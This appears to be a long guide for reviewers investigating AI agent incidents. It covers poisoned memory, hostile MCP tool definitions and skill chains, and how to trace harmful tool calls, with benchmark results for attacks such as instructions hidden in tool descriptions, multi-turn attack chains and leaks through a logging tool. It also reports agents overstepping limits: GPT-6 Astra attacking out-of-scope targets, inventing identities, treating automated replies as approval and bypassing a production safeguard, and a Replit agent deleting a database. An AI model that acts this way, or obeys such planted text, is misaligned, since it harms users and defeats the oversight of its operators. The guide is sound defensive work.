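This is good evidence that companies are trying to influence assistants' memories. Microsoft demonstrated the method with an invented website, which an assistant listed among its saved memories as a trusted source. But the post doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many memories changed, or how many later answers were biased. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a poisoned recommendation, are hypothetical. The results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

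Microsoft raises a risk beyond advertising, though it doesn't report a case. Many of the sites had comments or forums, and an assistant that remembers a site as authoritative might give more weight to anything strangers post there.

Microsoft suggests finding affected users by searching email, chat messages and click records for links that open an assistant with words like "remember" or "trusted source" in the prompt. A matching click shows only that someone opened the link, so the reviewer then has to check that person's saved memories for changes. The search will miss prompts with other wording, and it will miss clicks on website buttons unless it includes browser or web traffic records.

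Microsoft also advises users to ask the assistant why it recommends a product. The answer may reveal the memory, but it comes from a model with that memory in its context, so the saved entries are better evidence.

### Checking a memory store

A Cisco researcher compares agent memory to a "persistent control surface" in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026). Reviewers can check this memory as they would any settings that affect a system's behavior, starting with who may write to it.

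Saved memory can change through the agent's memory tool, background managers, staff, import features, or any program that can edit the files. The reviewer compares changes in the memory store with the log of memory writes. If an entry changed without a logged write, the change came from outside the logged process, as in MemoryTrap. The reviewer also compares each configuration file, including any that arrived with a repository, with the last version a person approved.

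Each entry should keep a record of its origin:

- the session and the message, document or tool result it came from
- the author of that text, as far as the software can establish it
- the original wording, before any rewriting
- the program that saved it, and when
- the later sessions that retrieved it

The label "Source: conversation" on a saved entry is too vague, because a conversation contains text from users, websites and the agent itself. If the agent repeated a claim from a document and a manager saved the reply, the entry should name the document as its source. An entry without a known origin shouldn't justify a payment or a permission change, however reasonable it sounds.

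The reviewer then checks whether the software enforces the separation between users and between projects. Separate folders didn't help in MemoryTrap, because the same account could write to all of them. Yang and colleagues ran tests in which one memory served several areas of work. With four of the five systems, text planted in one area led to the harmful action during tasks in another, though less often than in its own area. To test the separation, the reviewer can save a harmless, distinctive note as one test user and search for it as another. The shop's memory would fail this check because it is designed so that every customer's session reads the same store.

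Deleting the original entry may leave copies behind. When an agent acts on a planted memory, the record of that session can enter memory too, and some systems also rewrite older notes to link them with new ones. In Yang and colleagues' main comparison, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved planted text retrieved at least one such copy, depending on the memory system. They didn't test deletion, but at these rates, removing only the original entry would probably often fail. Memora could also return a harmless fact along with the full session record linked to it, which sometimes contained the planted text.

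The reviewer therefore searches summaries, linked notes, session records and search indexes for the claim's meaning as well as its exact words. After deleting the entry, the reviewer repeats the search that found it and confirms that no version of it appears in the results. In a case like MemoryTrap, the reviewer must also remove the hooks and shell settings, because a hook left in place can add the same instruction to the context before the next prompt.

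At the shop, someone might delete the March note but leave a summary of the April session, which records that the agent refunded damaged goods without photographs. The summary is accurate, but the agent could read it in May as a precedent. The shop can either add to the summary that the refund was a mistake, or remove it from the agent's searchable memory and keep a copy for the investigation.

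## Checking tool definitions and third-party tools

Tool definitions are also part of the context. Each one lists a tool's name, description and arguments. The model reads all the definitions at every decision, so whoever writes one can influence how the agent uses its other tools, even if the agent never calls the tool being defined.

Suppose the shop connects its support agent to a courier's parcel-tracking tool. The tool's description includes instructions for looking up a parcel, followed by a statement that this courier's customers qualify for refunds without photographs. A customer writes in about a broken vase, and the agent issues a refund without asking for a photograph. The agent had no reason to track the parcel, so the log contains a refund but no call to the courier's tool. A reviewer who read only the customer's message and the earlier tool results would find nothing wrong.

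### How MCP delivers definitions

Under the Model Context Protocol, the agent's software is the client and the courier runs a server. Definitions reach the model in three steps:

1. The client requests the server's list of tools.
2. The server returns the list, with a definition for each tool.
3. The client adds the definitions to the text that the model receives, often in the system prompt.

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) writes the combined text as *p* ⊕ *T* ⊕ *T*ᵐ, where *p* is the system prompt, *T* is the list of legitimate tools, *T*ᵐ is the attacker's list and ⊕ joins pieces of text. The courier's sentence about refunds is therefore in the same text as the shop's refund rules.

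A definition can also include annotations, such as a label marking the tool as read-only. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog describes all annotations as hints that may not match what the tool does. Clients must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server. If a client skips the approval prompt for any tool marked read-only, the tool's author effectively decides whether the user is asked for approval.

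Tool names are also unreliable. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification recommends unique tool names within a server, but two servers can still offer tools with the same name.

Tool definitions can change while an agent is in use. Since the July revision by Model Context Protocol (2026), each list of tool definitions comes with a period during which the client may reuse it. In an example on the Model Context Protocol (2026) caching page, this period is five minutes, and the client fetches the list again when it expires or when the server announces a change. Nobody approves the new definitions in that exchange. The Model Context Protocol (2026) page on tools only recommends the announcement, and a hostile server could leave it out.

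The July revision also forbids tool lists from varying between connections, so a reviewer using a test connection should receive the same definitions as the live system. A dishonest server could break this rule too.

### Four patterns in hostile definitions

| Pattern | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| A hidden instruction | The tracking tool's description directs the agent to include the customer's full record in every lookup |
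| A change after approval | The courier adds that instruction a month after the shop approved the tool |
| Influence on another server's tool | The tracking tool's description contains a rule about refunds |
| A misleading name or description | A second server offers a near-copy of the refund tool and describes it as the recommended one |

Researchers usually call the use of such text "tool poisoning". MITRE's ATLAS technique *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* (AML.T0110) also covers hidden code and redirected output. But it describes the compromise of harmless tools already in the agent's environment, so it doesn't quite fit a tool that was malicious when it was installed. A finding should therefore give the identifier and state which part of the tool was malicious and since when.

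### Results from MCP Security Bench

Zhang and colleagues took 304 working tools from MCP servers and altered them to make 405 hostile ones. They combined these with 65 ordinary tasks to produce 2,000 test cases, some of which also used hostile tool results. Ten models ran the tools through MCP, and the researchers judged each attack by its effect on the test environment.

When the description contained a harmful instruction, the attack succeeded 20.2% of the time on average. The rate was 0% for Llama 3.3 70B, 48.9% for GPT-5 and 66.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

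An unnecessary argument worked much better, with an average of 76.5% and 98.8% for GPT-5. This attack needs no instruction, because the agent fills in a field that the tool lists as one of its inputs. In the published examples, the field is for the name of the language model, which isn't secret, and agents might be more careful with a password. Still, a reviewer who reads only the tool's description and not its arguments would miss the attack.

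The benchmark tests misleading names and promotional descriptions only in combination with a second attack, so its results are easy to misread. When a promoted tool returned a false error containing harmful instructions, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 just 1.3% of the time. When the promoted tool had an unnecessary argument instead, they succeeded 86.3% of the time. The promotion evidently worked on GPT-5, so the 1.3% rate reflects its resistance to false errors.

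Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions and using tools. GPT-5 is an exception. It completed 84.3% of users' tasks under attack, one of the highest rates, but its overall attack success rate was 37.2%, below the average of 40.4%. Weak models may also look safer than they are, because carrying out an attack takes some skill with tools.

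### Tools that change on a web page

WebMCP is a newer protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to an agent in the browser. Scripts on the page, including those from advertisers and other outside companies, can register these tools. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested what a hostile script could do during four tasks, ranging from searching a knowledge base to updating a graphics driver. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the hostile tool and task data reached the attacker.

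| What the script did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average share of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced a real tool with one of the same name | 100% | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Took the name before the real tool could register | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Added a tool with an instruction in its description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 81% |
| Put the instruction in a description of 1,203 words | 35% | 0% | 72% | 85% |
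| Added a tool with a neutral name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |

The success of the first two attacks hardly depends on the model, because the model cannot detect that a familiar name now belongs to a different tool. The success of attacks through descriptions varies widely between models. Making the description longer stopped the attack on Claude and made it slightly more effective on Gemini, so a test on one model does little to predict the result on another.

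Replacing a tool usually broke the user's task at the first step, which someone might notice, though a more careful attacker could presumably make the replacement return the expected result as well. When the instruction was in the tool's description instead, the agent usually finished the task, so the user had no obvious reason to look further.

The evidence that replacing a tool partway through a session works is weaker than these figures suggest. In a separate timing test, the replacement always worked if it happened before the agent started, but never after the agent had fetched its tool list. Adding a new tool partway through did work. The attack with an instruction in the description succeeded in 82% of runs before any sensitive data entered the context, 62% afterwards and 28% just before the final action.

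The study's results for the read-only label conflict: the label alone led to success in 87% of runs in one test and 6% in another. The first test covered a single task, and its figures for each model are all multiples of 20%, which suggests as few as five runs per model. Neither result is a good basis for ranking the label as a risk. Lee and colleagues also attribute a 39% success rate to a plausible business name alone, although that tool's description warned about what might go wrong without the tool.

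Two simple defences reduced the success rate to 0% for every attack in the table that had worked. One tied each tool name to the site that registered it, and the other limited the data that outside tools could receive. The agent still called the target tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. A reviewer should therefore record separately whether the tool was called and whether data leaked. All these tests used a software imitation of WebMCP rather than a browser's built-in version, where the results may differ.

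### Why a single-round test can mislead

Testing a suspicious tool definition by giving the agent one short request can go wrong, as *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper's simple attack used a fake translation tool whose description directed the agent to call it whenever retrieved text contained a corrupted passage. The researchers placed such a passage in one round of a 20-round task, where a round is one tool call and its result. They tried every position from the second round to the last and ran each 20 times.

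Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model, sometimes called the fake tool in early rounds but almost never later, and the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B never called it. The smaller model had apparently been overlooking the corrupted text, because it called the tool about 90% of the time at every position when the researchers started its reasoning with a mention of that text. Neither model had avoided the tool because it recognised an attack.

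Reviewers who see a test attack succeed in an early round may therefore overestimate the danger over a long task. They also can't assume the agent is safe if the attack fails, because it may have missed the text and could notice it next time, or the attacker could find better wording.

SEAL is an optimised attack that largely overcomes the fading. Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of it with the simple attack at 52 positions across seven tasks of 6 to 10 rounds. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the simple attack worked at 4 positions and the two SEAL versions at 39 and 41. On Llama-3.1-8B, the simple attack worked at 38 positions and the SEAL versions at 47 and 40. Fading is therefore common but not universal, and a reviewer can't count on it.

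These results come from small, older models with only two or three tools, and the researchers had tuned the attack on the same model they tested. They report that one version also worked on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the hostile tool, so the success rates don't measure damage. The practical lesson for reviewers is to place the triggering text at several points in a task of realistic length.

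### Skills that are harmless alone and harmful together

The skills that agents load can combine written instructions, scripts and reference files. Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, divided a harmful aim among several skills so that each change looked reasonable by itself. One of their cases concerns a company with 11 weeks of cash left and an auditor's warning that it might not survive:

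1. The first skill extracts information from the company's earnings call and files such warnings under regulatory disclosures.
2. The second scores the tone of the call and gives regulatory disclosures a low weight, on the grounds that investors already know about them.
3. The third writes a memo for executives and leaves out anything with a low weight.

The memo recommends buying or holding the shares and doesn't mention the cash shortage. A developer could defend each change as normal practice. The harm comes from the way each skill treats the previous one's output, so a reviewer who reads the skills separately has nothing to find. (This differs from a harmful chain of unmodified tools, because here someone has altered every link.)

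Zhu and colleagues built 213 cases from skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace, altering an average of 3.25 skills per case. Across three agent products and eight models, the attacks succeeded in 89.4% of runs. Average success rates by model ranged from 76.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% for Qwen 3 72B. In cases with three skills, restoring any one to its original version cut the success rate to 13–18%, which is good evidence that the combination caused the harm.

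The benchmark kept only cases that had already worked, so the 89.4% is not the chance that a new attack of this kind would succeed. Every altered skill had also passed a security scanner before entering the benchmark, so the scanners' poor results are unsurprising. Five scanners that examined skills one at a time passed 87% to 94% of the altered skills and 91% to 97% of the originals.

Scanning the skills together barely helped. Three scanners that did this passed 82% to 83% of the altered sets and 83% to 88% of the original ones. Giving a scanner all the text evidently isn't enough if it still looks for a suspicious part. Zhu and colleagues got better results by having a model summarise what each skill does and under what condition, work out what the skills would do in sequence, and then come up with a request for which the result would be unsafe. With this method, the share of altered sets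 that passed fell by more than 30 percentage points for ordered chains like the memo, but by less for other combinations.

An attacker needs the victim to install several altered skills. Companies often make this easier by approving a developer's whole suite in a single decision.

### Checking a new tool and its later versions

The reviewer first compares each tool's definition with the code behind it. The definition should be the raw text the client receives, including every argument's description. The code shows what the tool changes, where it sends its inputs and whether it needs all of them. The courier's tool needs only a parcel number to find a parcel, so an argument for the customer's full record would be a finding even if the description were harmless.

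Reviewers still need this comparison even if they read definitions for suspicious language. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a GPT-4o auditor caught every description with an openly injected command and raised no false alarms, but it missed all the SEAL descriptions and those from two methods that make a tool sound attractive.

The courier may not publish its code, or may run something different from what it publishes. The reviewer can still call the tool with test data and record all the data that leaves the shop, but can't see what the courier does with it. The reviewer should therefore list the tool's behaviour as unverified and judge the tool by the data it could receive.

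Next, the reviewer saves every definition with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character does, and compares that hash with the hash of each later version. MCP now recommends that servers return their tools in a consistent order, which helps prevent reordering from looking like a change. The log should also record which version the model had at each call, because a client may still be using an old list after the server has changed it. The hash will still match if the courier changes what its server does without changing the definition, so the reviewer also needs to repeat the tests with sample data.

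The reviewer then lists together all the tools and skills that one session can load. Duplicate or nearly identical names need an explanation, as does any definition that mentions another tool, is written as a required step before that tool, or sets rules for a task outside its own. For the tracking tool, a search for "refund" would find the problem. Combinations like the memo skills contain no such words, so the reviewer follows a few realistic requests through the whole set and notes what each component removes, relabels or passes on. The reviewer starts with components from the same publisher, since one person could have altered them all.

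When a tool, skill or server changes, reviewers have to repeat the comparison with the code for that component and the combined review for the whole set. They also need to run new tests when the model changes, even if every definition stays the same, because the long description that never worked on Claude worked in 72% of runs on Gemini. On a WebMCP page, an outside script can change the tools between visits, so the client has to save the definitions each time the agent uses the page.

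## Classifying the misuse of tools

Checking the inputs shows a reviewer what could have misled the agent. To find out whether any harm followed, the reviewer has to judge the tool calls, including those that ran without an error.

### Three questions for any call

1. Did someone entitled to authorise this action do so, either directly or by giving the agent a task that needs it?
2. Did the call affect the record, account or recipient that this person meant?
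3. Did the call keep to the limits set by the user and the operator?

Suppose a manager at the shop tells the support agent to refund the broken vase in order 5120, which cost $40, and to leave the rest of the order alone. The request could go wrong in three ways:

| What the agent did | Authorised action? | Intended target? | Constraints kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunded the vase, then marked the customer's record as a fraud risk | No, nobody asked for the mark | Yes | Yes |
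| Refunded $40 on order 5102, which belongs to someone else | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refunded all of order 5120, which came to $140 | Yes | Yes | No |

The shop's software accepts all these calls because the agent has permission to make them and both refunds are under the $200 limit. The reviewer finds the unwanted mark by comparing the list of calls with the request, and the wrong order by checking the call's arguments. The $140 refund is the easiest to miss because it broke a different limit, which may be several turns back or lost in a summary.

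Whether a tool call was authorised depends on who gave the instruction. A customer can ask for a refund but can't waive the shop's rule about photographs, and a web page can't authorise anything. The reviewer relies on the original request and the operator's rules, not the agent's later account of them.

### Recurring categories of misuse

The three questions establish that a call was wrong. The categories below describe how it did harm, and one call can belong to several.

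| Category | How it happens | Trace in the log | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent out through a permitted tool | The agent puts private data into the arguments of a tool that sends or writes | A recipient, document or field that the task didn't need | A reply to one customer includes another's address |
| Destructive or irreversible change | The agent deletes, overwrites or pays, and nobody can restore the earlier state | A write that affects more than the request named | The agent refunds 60 orders instead of 6 |
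| Use of the agent's credentials for someone who lacks them | Someone without permission asks, and the tool runs under the agent's broader account | The agent's account appears as the actor, and the requester appears only in the conversation | A customer gets the email address on someone else's record changed |
| Unsafe argument | The agent passes text to a tool that uses it carelessly in a command, file path, query or web request | Code, a path or an internal address in a field meant for a simple value | An "order number" containing a database command reaches an old lookup script |
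| Code execution | The tool exists to run code, and untrusted text influences the code | New processes, files or connections, often only in the operating system's log | A script that totals refunds includes a line from a customer's spreadsheet |
| Costly repetition | The agent repeats a call because nothing stops it | Many nearly identical calls | The agent looks up a lost parcel 4,000 times overnight on a paid service |
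| Harmful chain | Each call looks reasonable, but together they do damage | The order of the calls and what each one changed | The agent edits a contact address, then emails a case file to the address on record |

### Data sent out through a permitted tool

MITRE ATLAS technique AML.T0086, *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, covers sending sensitive information to an attacker in a tool's arguments. The destination can be an inbox, a document, a customer record or a generated image. The tool may be legitimate or supplied by the attacker.

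*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool supplied by the attacker. The user has enabled the attacker's MCP server alongside the one needed for the task, and a description on the attacker's server tells the agent to record its work with a logging tool. If the agent complies, it makes the calls the task needs, then an extra call to the logging tool, and then answers the user. The attacker wants the extra call to contain the user's request, the name of the server that handled the last legitimate call, that server's response and the agent's answer.

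The experiment used 555 requests, five servers (including GitHub and PayPal) and four models. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and server, the agent made the extra call in 62.64% to 100% of runs. In the other two, GPT-5 never produced a valid tool call, so its score of zero isn't evidence of resistance. When the agent made the extra call, an average of 76.55% to 95.64% of the four fields were correct, depending on the combination.

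Agents usually completed the user's task about as often with the attack as without it. In 16 of the 18 combinations, the attack changed the completion rate by at most 6.63 percentage points. The small changes on two of the servers mean little, because agents there completed no more than about 22% of tasks even without the attack. The exceptions were GPT-5 on GitHub and Mapbox, where the completion rate fell by 21.5 and 18.4 points.

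A user who checks only the answer would therefore probably miss the leak, but a reviewer who reads the calls will find one that the task didn't need. That call may still look legitimate, because companies keep logs for compliance and debugging. The reviewer can settle this by checking whether the operator's configuration requires the logging call and names that destination.

Screening the descriptions worked poorly. One detector marked all 100 hostile descriptions as safe. Another flagged 91 of them but also 85.53% of the harmless ones. Hu and colleagues also reproduced the attack in Cursor and Claude Desktop but did not measure how often it worked there. The attack depends on the client letting the agent call the logging tool without a separate authorisation check.

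### Destructive changes and the agent's credentials

Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes demonstrations by the security company Trend Micro in which a support ticket contained hidden instructions. In one, the agent encrypted every email address in a customer table, using the database's own encryption function and a key that only the attacker had. The attack installed no malware and started no new process, so a monitor looking for either would have found nothing. In another, the agent posted authentication tokens in a public comment thread. The audit log showed the agent's own account doing things it had permission to do.

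Park writes that these scenarios are not hypothetical, but doesn't identify any victims. Park bases the argument partly on a flawed database connector with more than 100,000 downloads, but that figure doesn't show how many companies connected it to an agent that reads tickets.

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with broad permissions that acts for someone with narrower ones. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of a tool that is meant to read the current user's documents but connects through an account with access to everyone's. A user could get a colleague's file by asking for it, without any hidden instructions.

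A customer's lookup of someone else's record is hard to spot in the log if every call runs under the same service account, because it appears in the same form as a lookup of their own. The reviewer needs a separate record of who made each request, and compares that person with the owner of the data. Park points out that database roles control which tables an agent can reach, but not which rows. That is true of ordinary table permissions, but PostgreSQL, the database used in these demonstrations, can also restrict rows if configured to.

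### Unsafe arguments and code execution

Sometimes a tool call is dangerous because the tool's own code is faulty. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. Of these, 43 were taint-style flaws, meaning that untrusted input could reach a sensitive operation without an adequate check.

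| Flaw | What the input can do | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | Run commands on the server | 27 |
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the permitted folder | 9 |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server fetch an address the attacker couldn't reach | 3 |
| Code injection | Run as part of the program | 2 |
| SQL injection | Change a database query | 2 |

One of the request forgery cases was in Markdownify, a server that converts web pages into a simple text format. Its code checked only that the address wasn't empty. An attacker could get the agent to request a page on the server's private network, and the tool would fetch it. The agent would have called the right tool with a properly formed address, so the only sign of misuse in the log would be where that address pointed. A contributor later restricted the tool to public web addresses, but a user warned that attackers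 could still get around the check.

Of the 53 vulnerabilities, 40 arose when an agent called a tool, and the other 13 when a client registered the server's tools. The study covers only reported flaws in open-source servers, so it can't be used to estimate how many servers are vulnerable. Shi and colleagues assumed that the attacker influences the user's prompt, but a poisoned document could presumably lead the agent to pass the same argument.

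The researchers then wrote 792 hostile prompts aimed at these flaws. GPT-4o, with no added defence, triggered the flaw at least once in 63.89% of test cases, so a reviewer can't assume that the model will detect a dangerous argument before sending it. Of the 41 published fixes the researchers examined, 4 left the flaw exploitable, so a fix doesn't prove that a server is safe. Fixes took an average of 37.3 days to appear, so the reviewer also checks which version of the server was running at the time of the call.

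Code execution does not require a flaw in the tool, because shell and script tools are meant to run commands. When Choi and colleagues forged a maintainer's comment on GitHub, the coding agents ran the attacker's command, and the shell worked as designed. The agent's log may contain only the script's name. To find out what the script did, the reviewer needs its text and the operating system's records of processes, files and network connections.

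### Harm that no single call reveals

If the agent looks up a lost parcel 4,000 times, each lookup passes the three questions because the task needs a lookup and the parcel is the right one, but the lookups are harmful in total. An attacker can cause such a loop with a page that always contains an instruction to try again, and a tool that returns an unclear error can cause one by accident. "Unbounded consumption" is sixth on OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language model applications, reproduced in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The reviewer groups calls by tool and arguments, then compares their count and cost with what the task could reasonably need.

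Chains are harder to find because the calls differ from each other. *STAC* (Li, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to compress an important document. The user then asks it to delete the original, since the compressed copy contains everything, and finally to save disk space by deleting all compressed files, which destroys the only remaining copy.

A check that examines one tool call at a time can't reliably stop harm that depends on what earlier calls did. For example, the command to delete all compressed files is the same whether or not the originals still exist. The check has to give the same answer in both cases, so it will either block ordinary tidying or allow a document to be lost. A better model wouldn't help if its input were still only the call. A person asked to approve the deletion has the same problem unless the prompt states that no other copy remains.

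Li and colleagues built 483 attacks of this kind in simulated settings such as banking, travel and office work:

1. GPT-4.1 planned a chain of two to six calls in which only the last was harmful.
2. The same model ran each call in the test environment and repaired any that failed.
3. A second model, Qwen3-32B, wrote innocent-sounding user messages leading to every call except the last. The researchers placed these messages, with the calls and results, in the history as if the agent had already made the calls.
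4. GPT-4.1 then planned up to three more messages to get the agent under test to make the last call, and also scored the result.

Across eight models, the attack succeeded in an average of 80.0% of cases after one message and 91.2% after three. The final rates ranged from 77.8% for Magistral Small to 95.0% for GPT-4.1 mini. Agents explicitly refused in less than 4% of cases.

The 91.2% is the rate at which agents finished a chain that someone else had started, with no chance to refuse the earlier steps. Li and colleagues reasonably argue that an attacker with a stolen account or access to the stored history could forge those steps, but the figure isn't the success rate for a whole attack carried out live.

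The chain also accounts for less of the success than the total suggests, because in many cases the agent would have carried out the harmful last step without it. Across 390 of the cases, a single request for that step, with no earlier history, worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack. Some of that difference may come from repeated attempts, since the full attack allowed up to three messages.

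In a smaller test on working MCP tools for files and web browsing, the rate was 35.5% with prepared chains and 12.5% without them. The attacker saw only the tool definitions and had to discover the rest. Li and colleagues report 32 matched tasks on GPT-4.1, but no whole number of tasks out of 32 gives 35.5%, so at least one run was probably missing. The models in the main test are now old, and GPT-4.1 may have scored its own attacks too highly.

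Having the agent consider the whole conversation was not enough either. One prompt required GPT-4.1 to weigh harms and benefits over the full history before each call. It lowered attack success from 87.4% to 58.6% after the first message, but by the third the rate was back to 86.7%. A set of guidelines learned from earlier attacks did better, with a final rate of 78.1%. When the researchers showed the attacker's planning model the exact text of a defence, it did 7 to 10 points worse, apparently because it stopped relying on the conversation and began arguing against the defence. A more capable attacker could ignore the extra information, so the drop reflects the planner's weakness more than the defences' strength.

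In a later revision of the paper, Li and colleagues cite studies that found similar combinations in coding tasks, skill marketplaces and systems where one agent divides work among others. They also cite MAGE, a monitor that tracks safety-relevant events during a session and greatly reduced the success of their attack chains. That test replayed fixed attacks, so it doesn't show how well the monitor would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

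A reviewer can compare the state before the first tool call with the state after the last. In the document example, there was one file before the calls and none after, so the reviewer asks whether anyone authorised that result. Each message contains a request that is plausible on its own, but none of the requests is to destroy the document.

### Misuse without an attacker

Many of these failures can occur without poisoned content. Replit's 2025 database deletion is one example, since Sotiropoulos's account mentions no outside instruction. The deletion fails the first of the three questions because the agent invented the task.

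The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied a different failure in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI tested Astra in a simulation before its release, with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply chain attack on targets outside the test's scope, getting hostile code into software that other people use. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra's methods included inventing identities to deceive developers and posting from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

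AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed the attack. Help Net Security doesn't report how often this happened with the clearer wording, so it's hard to tell how much of the 29.2% came from confusion about the scope.

Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A reviewer reading the log could easily mistake that exchange for authorisation. The reviewer has to check who replied and whether they approved the specific action.

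The Replit case caused real damage, but it is a single incident and can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. AISI's test produced rates that can be compared between models, but the targets were simulated. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have behaved differently if it recognised the simulation. The causes also seem to differ, since the Replit agent acted on a task that didn't exist, while Astra went outside its limits to complete a real one.

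A reviewer can separate three explanations by looking at what was in the context before the call:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent relied on a false belief, and the action would have been acceptable if the belief were true | The context contained the correct fact, and the agent had acknowledged it |
| Overreach | The agent had read a clear limit and went past it to finish its task | The limit was missing, ambiguous or lost in a summary |
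| Outside influence | Text from someone other than the user or operator supplied the action, target or argument | The agent makes the same call when that text is removed |

These explanations can overlap. For example, a false bank account planted in an email is outside influence that works by causing an error. The rerun in the last row is part of tracing a call to its source.

By this test, the Replit deletion looks like an error, though it would also be overreach if the agent had been told not to change the database. Astra's attacks under the clearer instructions are better evidence of overreach. Anthropic has described four incidents that began with a testers' error. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Claude had permission to attack, but the targets were real. If a transcript shows that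 an agent recognised a target as real and continued anyway, the reviewer should treat the calls after that point as overreach.

Unclear scope makes the judgement harder. In another exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks and later reported that agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations. OpenAI explains that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, while the agents had live internet access to download tools. AISI meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks. Such a prompt can leave an agent to guess about systems on neither list, so the reviewer records both what the operator intended and what the agent was told.

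Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's finding that every model it tested, not just Astra, sometimes tried an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach its goal in a cyber evaluation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a separate simulation with 54,218 tasks, in which Astra received 34 serious flags and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. In one of the flagged cases, Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script to get around a production safeguard. AISI's results put the two models in the opposite order, so a model's low rate of overreach in one kind of work is weak evidence about its rate in another.

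### Excessive agency

OWASP has a name for the design fault that lets a wrong decision by the model become a damaging action. OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that makes this possible whatever caused the model to go wrong, whether an injected instruction, an ambiguous request or an invented fact. It has three root causes:

- **Excessive functionality:** the agent has tools or functions that its work doesn't need.
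- **Excessive permissions:** a tool can reach more data or make more changes than the task requires.
- **Excessive autonomy:** the agent can take a high-impact action without independent verification or approval.

The vase refund can illustrate all of them. An agent that only issues refunds doesn't need a function that marks customers as fraud risks. If its payment account can refund any order, not just the current customer's, a mistyped order number can send money to a stranger. If nothing outside the model checks the amount against the manager's request, a $40 refund can become $140. The reviewer can record these faults before anything goes wrong, whereas a finding of tool misuse describes a particular call the agent made.

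Excessive agency rose from sixth on OWASP's 2025 list to third in 2026, behind prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, according to SC Media. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, which supports the project, describes this edition as the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. He considers excessive agency the risk on which the experts' views and the data match most clearly. Akamai, which also sells AI security products, calls the new list "more evolution than revolution". A rank doesn't show how often incidents occur, but the rise of excessive agency is consistent with the growing number of agents that can act as well as write.

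The invoice case from the start is harder to classify this way. The clerk's agent needed the payment tool and permission to pay suppliers, so neither was excessive. But the agent had too much autonomy, because it could pay a new account number without anyone confirming the change with the supplier.

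## Tracing a harmful tool call back to its source

After classifying a harmful call, the reviewer works backwards from it to find the injection point, the step at which the false or hostile content first entered the context. The source of that content affects what the team has to fix. If a forum post led to a wrong refund, the team can recover the money, but the post and any note the agent made from it will still be in place.

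### The records a trace needs

| Record | What to keep | What the reviewer can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context as sent | The exact text of every request to the model, including the system prompt, tool definitions and summaries | Establish what the model had read, or rerun the decision |
| Tool calls | The arguments, the raw result and the version of the result that entered the context | Match a value in a call to an earlier result, or notice a forged field |
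| Memory reads and writes | The text of each entry, its identifier and the step that created it | Connect a call to an earlier session |
| Approvals | Who approved which call, and what the prompt displayed | Tell an informed approval from a blind one |
| Versions | The model, its settings, the system prompt, the tools and the agent software | Recreate the conditions of the original decision |
| Identities | The user, the session and the account behind each call | Tell whose request the agent was carrying out, and with whose permissions |

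A single missing log record can add hours to an investigation. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent, produced a research report containing false information. The log contained the user's task, the research plan, links to web pages and the requests to the model provider. The analyst concluded that someone had poisoned the agent's knowledge base, but the log didn't record which file the program had read. The source code contained 1,895 calls that might have brought in outside content, and the log helped exclude only 377 of them. One extra log line with the file's path, written just before the program opened the file, would have identified it. The paper's tool, Origin, sorts such calls by the type of source they read from, and led to the right call in all eight test incidents. It is designed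 for applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, not for agents whose model chooses the next tool.

The GPT-Researcher log also contained links instead of page text. A page can change after the agent reads it, so a link doesn't preserve the evidence.

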